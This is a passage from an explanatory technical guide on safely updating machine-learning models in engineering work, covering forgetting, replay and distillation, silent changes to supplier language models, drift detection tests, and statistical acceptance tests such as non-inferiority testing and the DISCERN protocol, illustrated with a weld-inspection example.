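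Halfway through the 150 boxes, an update raised the accuracy of the advice from 80% to 85%. Workers' scores improved if the remaining errors were a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares only, but if the update introduced new errors, their scores fell below those of workers who had kept the 80% version. The update would have raised average earnings from nothing to 1 cent a box for a worker who accepted all the advice, so the loss came from workers still trusting the advice in cases where the old version had been right and the new one was wrong. Their performance settled again as they learned the new pattern. An inspector might take much longer to adjust, because the game showed each mistake at once, while a missed crack may not show up for years.

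Bansal and colleagues also checked how often ordinary retraining produces such updates. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, credit default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always improved performance, but the new classifiers kept only 40% to 76% of the old ones' right answers.

### What it costs to keep old skills

Developers can preserve what the old version does well, but this usually makes it harder for the new version to learn. The results for the 10,000 ship hulls show how much this effect varies between methods.

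| Training method | Error on oldest hulls | Error on newest hulls | Overall error | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New batch only | 4.07 | 0.53 | 25.7% | 17 min |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 4.02 | 0.52 | 25.2% | 19 min |
| Gradient episodic memory | 1.18 | 1.41 | 15.2% | 23 min |
| Replay | 1.03 | 0.68 | 11.5% | 23 min |
| Full retraining | 0.59 | 0.71 | 8.1% | 31 min |

Replay mixes a stored sample of old data with the new data. In the two-weight model, replaying the heated bracket would bring the weights to 2 and 0, which are right for both brackets. Samuel and Ahmed stored at most 20% of each dataset, and replay came closest to full retraining on all nine benchmarks. On the ship hulls, it cut the error on the oldest designs by three quarters, but its error on the newest designs was 28% higher than with training on the new batch alone.

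Replay works less well if the stored sample is narrow. When Kim and colleagues replayed only lithium compounds instead of a random tenth of the whole database, the model forgot noticeably more. A random fifth of a collection with 200 cracks would include only about 40, so a yard would do better to store every crack it has. Replay also takes more computing than plain fine-tuning, about 3 to 15 times as much in the tests by Tompa and colleagues.

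Gradient episodic memory also stores old examples, but it uses them as a brake. Before each training step, it alters the planned adjustment so that the error on the stored examples should not rise. On the ship hulls this protected the old designs about as well as replay did, but the error on the newest designs was twice as large. (Samuel and Ahmed had to limit the number of stored examples to keep the method faster than full retraining, which probably hurt it.)

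Elastic weight consolidation needs no stored examples during the update. It adds a penalty to the loss for moving weights that mattered to the old task:

(λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ,old is its value in the old version, and Fᵢ is its importance, which developers calculate from how steeply the error on old data changes when that weight changes. A larger λ protects more of what the old version learned but leaves the model less freedom to learn. The importance values do help identify which weights matter for accuracy. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights, accuracy began to fall rapidly at a noise level of 0.01, but when they put most of the noise on unimportant weights, accuracy stayed stable until the noise level reached about 0.1.

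In the two-weight model, raising w₁ while lowering w₂ by the same amount leaves the answer for the heated bracket unchanged, so this change should not be penalised. But the formula penalises each weight separately, and training will settle on a compromise that is wrong for both brackets. Calculating how weights matter in combination would fix this, but it takes too much computation for large models.

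The evidence on elastic weight consolidation is mixed. It barely helped with the ship hulls, where its errors were almost identical to those of training without protection, so the penalty may have been too weak. In the electrolyte study it clearly reduced forgetting but increased the energy errors for some oxides and nitrides. Kim and colleagues got their best results by combining it with replay. With replay alone, the bonds between lithium atoms in lithium nitride were too short to be physical, while the combination agreed closely with the reference calculation.

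### Training towards the incumbent's answers

Developers can also penalise negative flips directly. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for errors on examples that the old version got right. In their experiments with logistic regression, this prevented some of the new errors with little loss of performance, but each further reduction in these errors lowered performance by more. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), Martinez, Gal and colleagues improved this trade-off by about 20% on average by tailoring the penalty to individual users.

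The same penalty worked poorly for the deep networks that Yan and colleagues studied. It reduced negative flips from 6.4% to 5.7% on one dataset but increased them from 7.8% to 11.1% on another. A form of distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, worked better. Their version pulls the candidate's scores towards the incumbent's on every image, and six times as hard where the incumbent was right. Negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. With a factor of 21 instead of six, negative flips rose to 6.9% and the error rate to 33.6%.

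In that test, the incumbent and the candidate were the same kind of network trained on the same data, so the candidate could gain little accuracy by departing from the incumbent. Imitating the incumbent reduces accuracy more when the incumbent is poor. In another test, Yan and colleagues replaced a small network trained on half the data with a larger one trained on all of it. Distillation reduced the new network's negative flips from 3.6% to 2.4% but raised its error rate from 23.8% to 27.9%. Researchers are still looking for a better trade-off between negative flips and overall accuracy, for example in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

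Developers who don't have the old labels can also use the old model's predictions instead. Tompa and colleagues ran the general model on a varied set of structures and replayed its predictions as if they were labels. This preserved old skills about as well as replaying the original labels, so users can preserve these skills without access to the model's training data.

### When a full retrain is better

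Full retraining, which means training from scratch on the old and new data together, had the lowest overall error in all nine of Samuel and Ahmed's benchmarks. Replay took 17% to 59% less time, but the savings were small in absolute terms. On a machine with two graphics processors, full retraining took 31 minutes for the ship hulls described by parameters and under 6 hours for the slowest benchmark. A yard that updates its weld-inspection network twice a year and still has its old radiographs has little reason to accept more errors to save a few hours of computing.

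Replay makes more sense when updates are frequent or the model is large, especially if it gives up little accuracy. On the cars, which were represented as point clouds and learned in batches by body style, replay had an overall error of 3.4%, against 3.3% for full retraining, and took 39% less time. Plain fine-tuning can be enough when the component will only handle one narrow task, and Tompa and colleagues recommend trying it first for such components. Training from scratch on the new data alone is usually a poor substitute for either method. With only 60 examples of a chemical reaction, it gave force errors about three times as large as plain fine-tuning did.

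Retraining on all the data prevents forgetting, but random differences between training runs can still make the new version fail on cases the old one got right. In the pairs of networks that disagreed on a tenth of the images, both networks had been trained from scratch on the same data. Developers who cannot accept such losses can retrain on all the data and also train the new version to stay close to the old one's outputs on cases the old one got right.

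All of these methods, including full retraining, assume that the old answers are still right. After a client tightens the porosity limit, a candidate trained on the old labels will keep passing welds that exceed the new limit. The yard needs to relabel the affected radiographs before training on them again, and it should not count the candidate's disagreements with the incumbent on those radiographs as losses.

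## What if the supplier changes the model behind an engineering tool?

A yard that trains its own weld network decides when to retrain it. But its engineers may also use tools that write code, work through calculations, or compare weld procedures with a standard. These tools usually depend on a large language model, a very large neural network trained on text to produce text. The model runs on a supplier's computers and receives requests over the internet, so the supplier can change how the tool behaves without anyone at the yard installing anything.

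### Four ways the tool can change

The supplier may change a model's weights without changing its name. Many tools request a model by a general name, called an alias, and the supplier decides which version to run. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, traced one alias, "deepseek-chat", through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

Suppliers and tool vendors can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions they usually attach to each request. These instructions, which users rarely see, might limit the length of answers or forbid certain topics.

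Third, the supplier may change the software or hardware that serves the model. For example, it can cut costs by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantisation), which slightly alters the model's arithmetic. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven hosting companies, Together AI, disclosed the precision at which it serves each model.

Suppliers retire old versions, and the date can depend on the host. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's hosting service listed it until September. An engineer who doesn't know which host a tool uses won't know the deadline for testing a replacement.

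### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

The best-known measurement of such a change is now old, but people still argue about changed models in much the same way. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
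| Code that passed its tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with any surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Questions answered through a search program | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Medical exam questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

In the code test, the June version put formatting marks around its programs, so the automatic judge rejected most of them. With the marks removed, more of the programs worked than in March, though the test had only 50 problems. An engineer who copied code by hand might have thought the assistant had improved, while a script that passed the code straight to a simulation would have failed nine times out of ten. The search program worked better with the June version, because it needed answers in a set format that the March version often failed to follow.

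The result on prime numbers was more disputed. The first version of the study tested only primes. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study, tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". On this view, both versions were equally bad at the task, and only their usual guess had changed.

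On Chen and colleagues' revised test, which used 500 primes and 500 composites, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. A model that called every number prime would score 50%, so the March version, at 84.0%, must have done more than guess.

The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. The reply used only composites with no factor below 30, which make up about 5% of the composites in the range tested. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from the whole range, so most had a small factor. The March version could detect that 16,450 is even, and it seems to have answered "prime" by default when it found no easy factor. The June version skipped even the easy checks, and its answers averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 in March, although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

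Most of the fall therefore came from the June version not following the request for reasoning. When Chen and colleagues left out that request, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a much smaller gap. If different wording would have brought the reasoning back, the June version still had the ability and only its behaviour had changed.

An engineer can apply the same distinction between changed behaviour and lost ability when a tool starts failing. They can strip the formatting from the failed answers, reword the instructions and try again. If the right answers come back, a small change to the prompt or the script will fix the problem. If they don't, the engineer should treat the ability as lost and look for another model. Until someone finds the fix, though, changed behaviour can do as much damage as lost ability. According to the reply itself, it can break products built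 on these models.

Many individual outputs can also change when the average score changes only slightly, as with the weld network. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

### Two accounts from a supplier

Suppliers sometimes reduce quality by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that served its models. The company's later account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes three changes to its products, including the programming assistant Claude Code.

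| Change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 0.8% of requests to one model at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting produced stray characters and code errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Share not given |
| A compiler fault sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Late August 2025 | 4–12 September | Share not given |
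| The default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Most users kept the new default |
| A fault kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| A new instruction limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 3% drop on one evaluation |

The routing fault lasted 30 days before the first fix. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations missed the drop in quality partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes and could still finish a test task. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the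 problem look random.

The 16% also understates how many people were affected. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. One engineer could therefore have had repeated problems while a colleague noticed none.

In 2026 the weights did not change. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort lowered intelligence only slightly, and the company accepted that loss in return for faster answers. The deletion fault got through code reviews and automated tests, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. Several weeks of testing the limit on answer length showed no loss on the chosen evaluations, and the 3% drop appeared only when engineers ran a broader set. Meanwhile, according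 to Fortune (2026), a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

These are the supplier's own explanations, and outsiders can't check most of them. They are still unusually detailed, and a supplier that publishes nothing may have had just as many faults.

### What an engineer can check

An engineer should start by pinning a version, which means requesting one exact release instead of an alias. All nine suppliers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated or numbered names, but only five documented a name that users could pin. (One researcher did the scoring, from public documents and ordinary access, and a co-author checked the evidence.)

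Pinning a model version prevents the most obvious kind of change but does not guarantee the same behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured drift in a Claude model even though its supplier documents the model name as fixed. One measure halved while a closely related one stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change.

The next step is to record every setting that could affect an answer: the model's name, the host, the date, the system prompt if it is visible, the reasoning effort, the tool's own version and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Setting these values explicitly is safer than accepting the defaults. In March 2026, Claude Code users could choose a higher reasoning effort, but those who relied on the default got the level the supplier had chosen.

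The engineer then needs a set of solved problems from their own work, kept private so that the supplier cannot train on it. For a calculation helper, these might be beam deflections and bolt loads that someone has checked by hand. For a document checker, they might be old weld procedures with known errors.

Scoring the format and the answer separately keeps a stray formatting mark from being counted as an engineering error. A test set for a document checker also needs cases close to the pass mark, since an update can make the checker stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of models that grade essays and found no consistent direction of change. A measure of scoring agreement rose between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then fell by more between 4.5 and 4.6.

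Rerunning the set on a schedule, perhaps weekly and after any announced update, records which outcomes have changed. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding fresh cases each time and treats a changed outcome as a reason to inspect that case, since the new outcome may be better.

Each problem needs several runs, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Models often choose words partly at random by design, and other users' requests can slightly alter the hardware's arithmetic. When Chen and colleagues put opinion questions to the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed, far more than repetition alone would explain. Open-ended answers, such as a written design review, can also vary when nothing has changed. A drop from five correct runs out of five last month to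 none now deserves attention, but a drop from four to three probably doesn't.

### Testing whether it is the same model

A statistical test can look for a change without needing any right answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from a reference model, and the same number from the model under test. They score the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where the characters match. They then calculate:

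distance = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 · S(old, new)

Each S is the average similarity between two answers drawn from the samples in the brackets. If the models are the same, an old answer should resemble a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, so the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large the distance could get by chance, the engineer shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates it after each shuffle. If the original distance is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, the models probably differ.

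In simulations with known changes, the test used by Gao and colleagues had a median detection rate of 77.4%. They then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. When a supplier keeps its weights secret, the engineer has to use saved answers as the reference. These need to be collected when the tool is approved, because they can't be collected after the model changes.

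The test was much weaker at detecting one mild form of quantisation, and the distance it measured was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy on coding problems. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports a detection rate below 20% for quantised versions of smaller models. The paper also reports large distances between copies of the same model on different serving software, so an alarm does not prove that the weights have changed.

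Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests a single word or word fragment and compares, over time, the probabilities the model gives to the leading candidates. Checking one service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in the 19 OpenAI services. No supplier confirmed a change, although one they contacted replied that it made changes regularly.

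Only 23% of the services reachable through one large gateway returned these probabilities. For the others, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to come next, since even a tiny change in the model can change which one it produces. This method needs only the model's text output and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also rely on text alone.

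Even a daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate will raise three or four false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses sequential tests, which accumulate evidence over time and account for repeated checking. It makes sense to run a short identity test often and rerun the engineering problems when it raises an alarm, while keeping the scheduled reruns in case the identity test misses a change.

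### What these checks miss

Intermittent faults are hard to catch. Suppose a tool normally gets 5 of 100 stored test problems wrong, and then 16% of requests, the share affected in the worst hour of August 2025, go to faulty servers that get a quarter of them wrong. The expected number of errors rises to about 8. Chance alone often moves the count by two or three, so a single run could easily miss the fault. If only 0.8% of requests went to faulty servers, the expected number of errors would barely change.

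Engineers can also miss a loss if they test only the underlying model. In March 2026 the fault was in Claude Code itself, so an identity test sent directly to the model would not have detected it. Engineers should run their stored problems through the tool and settings they use for real work.

Even a clear alarm does not identify the cause, and a result with no alarm applies only to the kinds of problem in the test set. None of the nine suppliers gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model described in the published safety evaluation.

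### What to put in the contract

The contract can cover some of what testing cannot. It should name a fixed version and forbid changes to its weights or configuration. Better still, it could require a content hash, a short code that is calculated from the model's files and changes if they do. Abraham and Bucknall found one host, Replicate, that already identifies its versions this way.

The supplier should also have to give notice of changes outside the weights. Abraham and Bucknall propose disclosure rules for regulators that a buyer could adapt. The supplier would disclose any change to the system prompt, safety filters, routing, search components, available tools or computing budget. A measured shift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a large shift in ability a new evaluation. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, so a buyer would have to set limits using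 its own stored problems.

When a supplier retires a model, the buyer needs advance notice and a period when both versions are available, because it cannot compare the old model with its replacement once the old one is gone. The buyer also needs explicit permission to test. Six of the nine suppliers had terms that restricted benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

After a fault, the supplier should report the dates and, where its records allow, which of the customer's requests were affected. An engineer who knows only that 16% of requests went wrong in one hour cannot identify which bolt calculation to repeat.

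A small firm may be unable to negotiate any of this. It can instead download a model with public weights, run it on its own computers, and keep the serving software at a fixed version. The model may be less capable than the best commercial ones, but it will change only when the firm changes it.

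## How can a new version be shown to be no worse before it is installed?

An acceptance test works best when the candidate and the incumbent process the same cases, since neither can then benefit from an easier sample. For each case, the developers subtract the incumbent's loss from the candidate's, and they average the results:

Δ = average of (candidate's loss − incumbent's loss)

Statisticians call Δ the paired risk difference. A positive value means the candidate is worse. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, Δ is the rise in the error rate. The loss can also be a cost in pounds.

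A new version exactly as good as the installed one will look slightly worse in about half of all samples. Developers therefore choose a tolerance, ε, before the test, equal to the smallest loss in performance they would refuse to accept. They can still wrongly approve a version that is worse by ε or more, or wrongly reject one that is good enough. A wrong rejection loses some efficiency, while a wrong approval can cause an accident. It therefore makes sense to fix the chance of a wrong approval first, often at 5%, and then collect enough cases to keep wrong rejections rare.

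In the invented weld example, the candidate's error rate on 10,000 radiographs was 2.9 percentage points lower than the incumbent's (Δ = −2.9), but on the 200 cracked welds alone it was 2 points higher (Δ = +2).

### Only disagreements count

When both versions give the same answer, they have the same loss, whatever the truth is. The case adds zero to Δ. Let A be 1 for a case where the versions disagree and 0 for a case where they agree. Then:

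Δ = average of A × (candidate's loss − incumbent's loss)

If every loss lies between 0 and B, a single disagreement can contribute at most B in either direction. With ρ as the share of cases where the versions disagree, it follows that:

|Δ| ≤ B × ρ

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, bases a testing protocol on this bound and traces the underlying idea to a 1947 paper by the statistician Quinn McNemar.

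The two weld networks disagree on 458 of the 10,000 radiographs (84 negative flips and 374 positive flips). To tell which version did better on this sample, the yard only needs to determine the true condition of those 458 welds. Even before inspecting them, the yard knows that accuracy on the sample cannot have changed by more than 4.58 percentage points.

The bound is much weaker when the loss is measured in money. If a missed crack costs £49,000, the illustrative figure from Di Francesco and colleagues, the bound guarantees only that the candidate costs at most £2,244 more per radiograph. The actual difference is £4.90. To guarantee an extra cost of less than £5 without labels, the two versions would have to disagree on fewer than 1 radiograph in 9,800.

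Labelling only the disagreements also misses the 136 images that both networks misclassify, including 10 cracked welds. The result can therefore show that the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, but not that either is good enough. The yard would learn that the candidate missed four more cracks than the incumbent, but not what share of all cracks this was, because it would not know that there were 200 in total.

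Surrogate models need a different version of the bound, because two of them will almost never predict exactly the same stress. Balachandran shows that the bound can use the size of the disagreement instead of its frequency. For example, if two surrogates differ by 2 MPa on average, the candidate's mean absolute error cannot be more than 2 MPa above the incumbent's. An engineer can measure this difference on thousands of bracket designs without running a full simulation.

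### How many cracks are enough?

The networks disagree on 24 of the cracked welds, with 14 negative flips and 10 positive flips. If they were equally good at finding cracks, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 24 tosses would split at least this unevenly about 54% of the time. The test therefore gives almost no evidence about which network finds cracks better. The split on sound welds, 70 to 364, is far too uneven to be chance.

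Suppose the yard wants an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point loss, with a 5% chance of reporting a loss when there is none. If the versions keep disagreeing on 12% of cracked welds, the number of cracked welds it needs is roughly:

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.12 / 0.02² ≈ 1,850

The 1.645 comes from the 5% and the 0.842 from the 80%. As a check, 1,850 cracks would produce about 222 disagreements, with about 130 negative and 93 positive flips. The gap of 37 is about 2.5 times what chance alone typically produces (about 15, the square root of 222), as the formula requires.

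Only 2% of the yard's radiographs show cracks, so the yard would need about 92,500 radiographs from ordinary production to collect that many. Detecting a one-point loss would take four times as many. Comparing the versions on separate sets of welds would also take more cracks, about 3,000 for each version.

Production samples are therefore a poor source of evidence about rare and dangerous faults. The yard should run both versions on every stored radiograph of a crack and on radiographs of test pieces with deliberate flaws, all of which are already labelled. The installed version's years in service are not enough by themselves, because the new version did not produce that record.

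The yard can also reduce the number of cracks it needs for the comparison by making the versions disagree less. The required sample is proportional to the disagreement rate, so if developers train the candidate to stay close to the incumbent and disagreement on cracks falls from 12% to 3%, about 460 cracks are enough. If the yard cannot get that many, it has to accept a larger tolerance when comparing the versions on cracks, keep the incumbent, or leave the final decision on possible cracks to a person.

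### A loss nobody detected can still be there

A common rule is to approve a candidate unless the test shows a statistically significant loss. A yard following this rule would approve the weld candidate, since a 14 to 10 split is not significant. The rule also makes approval easier when testing is poor, because a yard that tests on only 20 cracked welds would almost never find a significant loss.

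In a non-inferiority test, developers assume that the candidate is worse than the incumbent by at least a set tolerance until the data show otherwise. They approve it only if the largest loss still compatible with the data is smaller than that tolerance. For the 200 cracked welds, a 90% interval for the difference runs from about 2 points better to 6 points worse. With a tolerance of 2 points, the yard would keep the incumbent.

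The choice between the two rules matters a great deal when developers check several slices, as Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) show in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. They simulated candidates that slightly exceeded the tolerated loss on one slice (0.022 against a tolerance of 0.020) and were clearly better on all the others, with 512 test cases per slice.

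| Rule | Bad candidates approved, 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve unless a loss is significant | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Approve if the measured loss is within tolerance | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Non-inferiority test on every slice | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The first rule gets worse as slices are added because it includes the usual correction for multiple tests, which raises the evidence required from each test as the number of tests grows. These tests are meant to detect harm, so the correction makes harm harder to detect.

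The non-inferiority test needs no such correction. Because a candidate has to pass on every slice, one that is unacceptable on any slice has at most a 5% chance of passing overall, however many slices there are. But this requirement also makes good candidates less likely to pass. If a good candidate has a 90% chance of passing on each of eight independent slices, it has only a 43% chance of passing on all eight.

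Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on real networks that read handwritten digits, with one slice per digit and a tolerance of 3 points. The procedure kept the incumbent every time, even in a second experiment where the candidates were more accurate on average. With only 35 to 37 test images per digit, the statistical bound they used allows for a chance error of about 41 points. Reducing that to 3 points would take roughly 6,700 images per digit. The bound doesn't account for how rarely the versions disagree, and a test that did would need far fewer images. But a yard with a few dozen examples of each fault should still expect to keep its incumbent most of the time.

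### DISCERN

Balachandran's protocol, called DISCERN, runs on live cases while the incumbent stays in charge. It works as follows:

1. Both versions process every incoming case, but only the incumbent's answer takes effect. The software counts how often they disagree.
2. From this count, the software calculates an upper limit on the disagreement rate. If that limit multiplied by the largest loss B is below ε, the developers can approve the candidate without a single label.
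3. If it is not, the software picks disagreements at random for an expert to label. With a one-in-two chance of being picked, each labelled disagreement counts double, to stand in for one that nobody checked.
4. The software keeps updating an interval for Δ. The developers approve the candidate once the whole interval is below ε, and reject it once the whole interval is above zero.

A candidate that is slightly worse but within the tolerance can correctly receive either verdict. The developers also have to know nothing about the right answer for a case when they decide whether to label it. If they add a weld to the sample because it later leaked, they bias the estimate.

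Checking such a test every day and stopping when the result is clear raises the error rate if the test uses an ordinary confidence interval. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) simulated updates exactly at the acceptable limit. Recalculating an ordinary 5% bound after every five cases led to wrong approval in 33% of the simulations. DISCERN instead uses confidence sequences, which are wider intervals that stay valid however often the results are checked.

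Balachandran tested the protocol on 785 pairs of old and new models, mostly classifiers of text, documents and images. The tolerance was 1 point in the main results. Of 1,672 audits of acceptable updates, 56% ended in approval without any labels. In the 163 audits where the versions disagreed too often for that, the median number of labels was 327, compared with 2,906 when the same test labelled every case.

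The interval missed the true value of Δ in 1 of 4,290 runs, although the design allowed for 5%. When the candidate was at least 2 points worse than the incumbent, the protocol flagged it within 5,000 cases in 651 of 660 runs. It raised no flags in the 2,406 runs where the candidate was as good as the incumbent. The detection rate was lower, about 92%, for small language models that Balachandran had fine-tuned.

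His results also show why labels are still needed when the disagreement rate is high. One kind of update, which compressed the model by simplifying its weights, lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points, although an engineer might expect it to be harmless. Quantisation, another form of compression, barely reduced accuracy.

The weld candidate would pass DISCERN if the loss were plain error, because the candidate is more accurate overall. DISCERN can give a separate result for each slice of the data, but the yard has to sort the cases into slices before labelling them. The yard can sort by material or plate thickness, but not by whether a live radiograph shows a crack, because that is what it is trying to find out. It therefore still needs the test on stored cracks.

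### Updates that should change some answers

Some updates are meant to change answers, as when a client tightens the porosity limit. A cap on total disagreement between the old and new versions would count these intended changes against the new version, while a test of average accuracy would not show whether the network's answers about cracks had also changed.

Usama and Qadir propose that developers declare a change envelope, the set of cases where an update will change answers. Before training, the developers write a rule that identifies these cases and publish a hash of the rule, so that any later edit would show. After training, they run both versions on ordinary cases and measure the leakage, the share of cases outside the envelope where the answer changed. This needs no labels. In the yard's case, the envelope could be all radiographs that show pores above a certain size.

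The developers have to define the region before they see what changed, because otherwise they could draw it around those changes. They should also report how much of the work the region covers, since a region that includes every case has no leakage by definition.

The experiments used language models answering 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. The researchers trained two mid-sized models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on narrow tasks and measured what else changed. These are some of the results for Qwen.

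| Update | Leakage, ordinary training | Leakage, anchored training | Intended gain, ordinary | Intended gain, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 9.9% | 3.3% | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Legal questions | 9.5% | 2.2% | 8.1 points | 6.9 points |
| New rule for filing news articles | 21.8% | 1.6% | 82.7 points | 84.3 points |

Only about a third of the answers changed by the ordinary medical update were answers to medical questions. The changes outside medicine were not visible in overall accuracy, which rose by 1.1 points there even though 7.7% of the answers switched between right and wrong.

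The news update was meant to file science and technology articles under business. In the training examples, business was always option C, and the model partly learned to prefer the letter C. Over 80% of the answers that changed outside the declared region switched to C. Shuffling the options during training reduced leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%. An inspection network could learn a similar false rule if all the new porosity images came from one detector.

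Anchored training adds a penalty whenever the candidate's probabilities move away from the incumbent's on a set of ordinary unlabelled questions. Yan and colleagues used a similar method, distillation, to reduce negative flips, but they applied the penalty to the training examples themselves. When Usama and Qadir also tried applying it to the training examples, a mild penalty left between 4.2% and 7.5% leakage, and a strong one nearly cancelled the news update, cutting its effect on Qwen from 83 points to 2.4. Applying the penalty to other questions lets the model learn the new task.

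With anchoring, the researchers could certify leakage below 5% for all six combinations of these three updates and two models, after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled cases each. No update made with ordinary training passed. The results held on a separate set of questions kept aside until the end.

Anchoring reduced Qwen's gain on a larger set of medical questions from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. It also removes helpful changes outside the region, because leakage includes every change, good or bad. Anchoring did not work for every model, as no version of a third model, Mistral-7B, passed reliably.

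A low average can also hide a badly affected slice. In one experiment, the researchers taught the models 400 false facts. The anchored version of Qwen leaked only 5.3% overall, but it changed about nine in ten answers to questions about closely related facts. Developers should declare important slices and test them separately, as with accuracy.

Nobody could certify that a candidate would change no more than 5%, or even 10%, of open-ended answers, because the unchanged model's own answers varied by more than that. Grouping the requests to the unchanged model differently altered fewer than 1% of its multiple-choice answers. In open-ended chat, it changed the substance of 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's, as judged by another language model, since one different word early in a long response can change everything after it. The anchored candidates changed 23% to 25% of responses for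 Qwen and 28% to 36% for Llama.

For a tool that writes design reviews, a yard could instead test a decision extracted from the text, such as whether the tool accepts a weld procedure. Some evidence supports this. When the models answered the multiple-choice questions in free text and the researchers compared only the chosen options, five of the six anchored candidates still passed.

### Choosing and judging on the same data

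Developers rarely test just one candidate. They may train fifty with different settings and put forward the one with the best score. That score probably overstates how well the candidate will perform, because it is likely to reflect some luck as well as quality.

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this leads to a bad decision. For each update he picked the best of a set of alternatives (173 for tasks with two classes), then checked it on reference data not used in the choice. If developers had accepted every update that improved the validation score, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates would not have improved results on the reference data, depending on the collection of datasets. This share was highest, at 38% to 64%, when the apparent gain was half a point or less.

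His remedy, the BRIDGE gate, uses only labels that the developers already have. It divides 1,800 labelled cases into three parts, chooses the best candidate on two parts, and tests it on the third. It repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. To allow for chance, the software draws 20,000 random resamples of the combined results and calculates the gain in each. The update passes if the gain exceeds half a point in at least about 95% of them. Developers then use all 1,800 cases to choose the version to install.

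Sunaryono compared the gate with other rules on 11 datasets not used to design it. A useful update here is one that gained more than half a point on the reference data.

| Rule | False improvements among accepted updates | Useful updates accepted per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any gain | 19.1% | 59.5 |
| Choose on two thirds of the cases, judge on one third | 1.3% | 13.4 |
| Choose on half, judge on half | 3.2% | 16.2 |
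| Corrected t-test, choosing again in every split | 2.3% | 29.8 |
| BRIDGE | 1.1% | 24.9 |

All the rules that separated choosing a candidate from judging it did well. The corrected t-test accepted more useful updates than BRIDGE, and the difference in false improvements between them could be due to chance. The separation probably matters more than which rule is used. McNemar's test, which assumes that developers chose the candidate before looking at the data, let through 12.0% false improvements when they chose it afterwards.

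Careful checks reject some real improvements. On these datasets, BRIDGE rejected more than half of the useful updates because the available cases did not provide enough evidence for them.

The gate's decision also depends on the score used. In a retrospective medical test, the score treated one correctly identified patient as worth four false alarms. None of the 1,199 updates that passed was a false improvement by this measure, but the number of patients flagged rose from 98 to 386 per 1,000. A yard that ran the gate on overall accuracy would probably approve the weld candidate without learning about the lost cracks.

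### How a test set wears out

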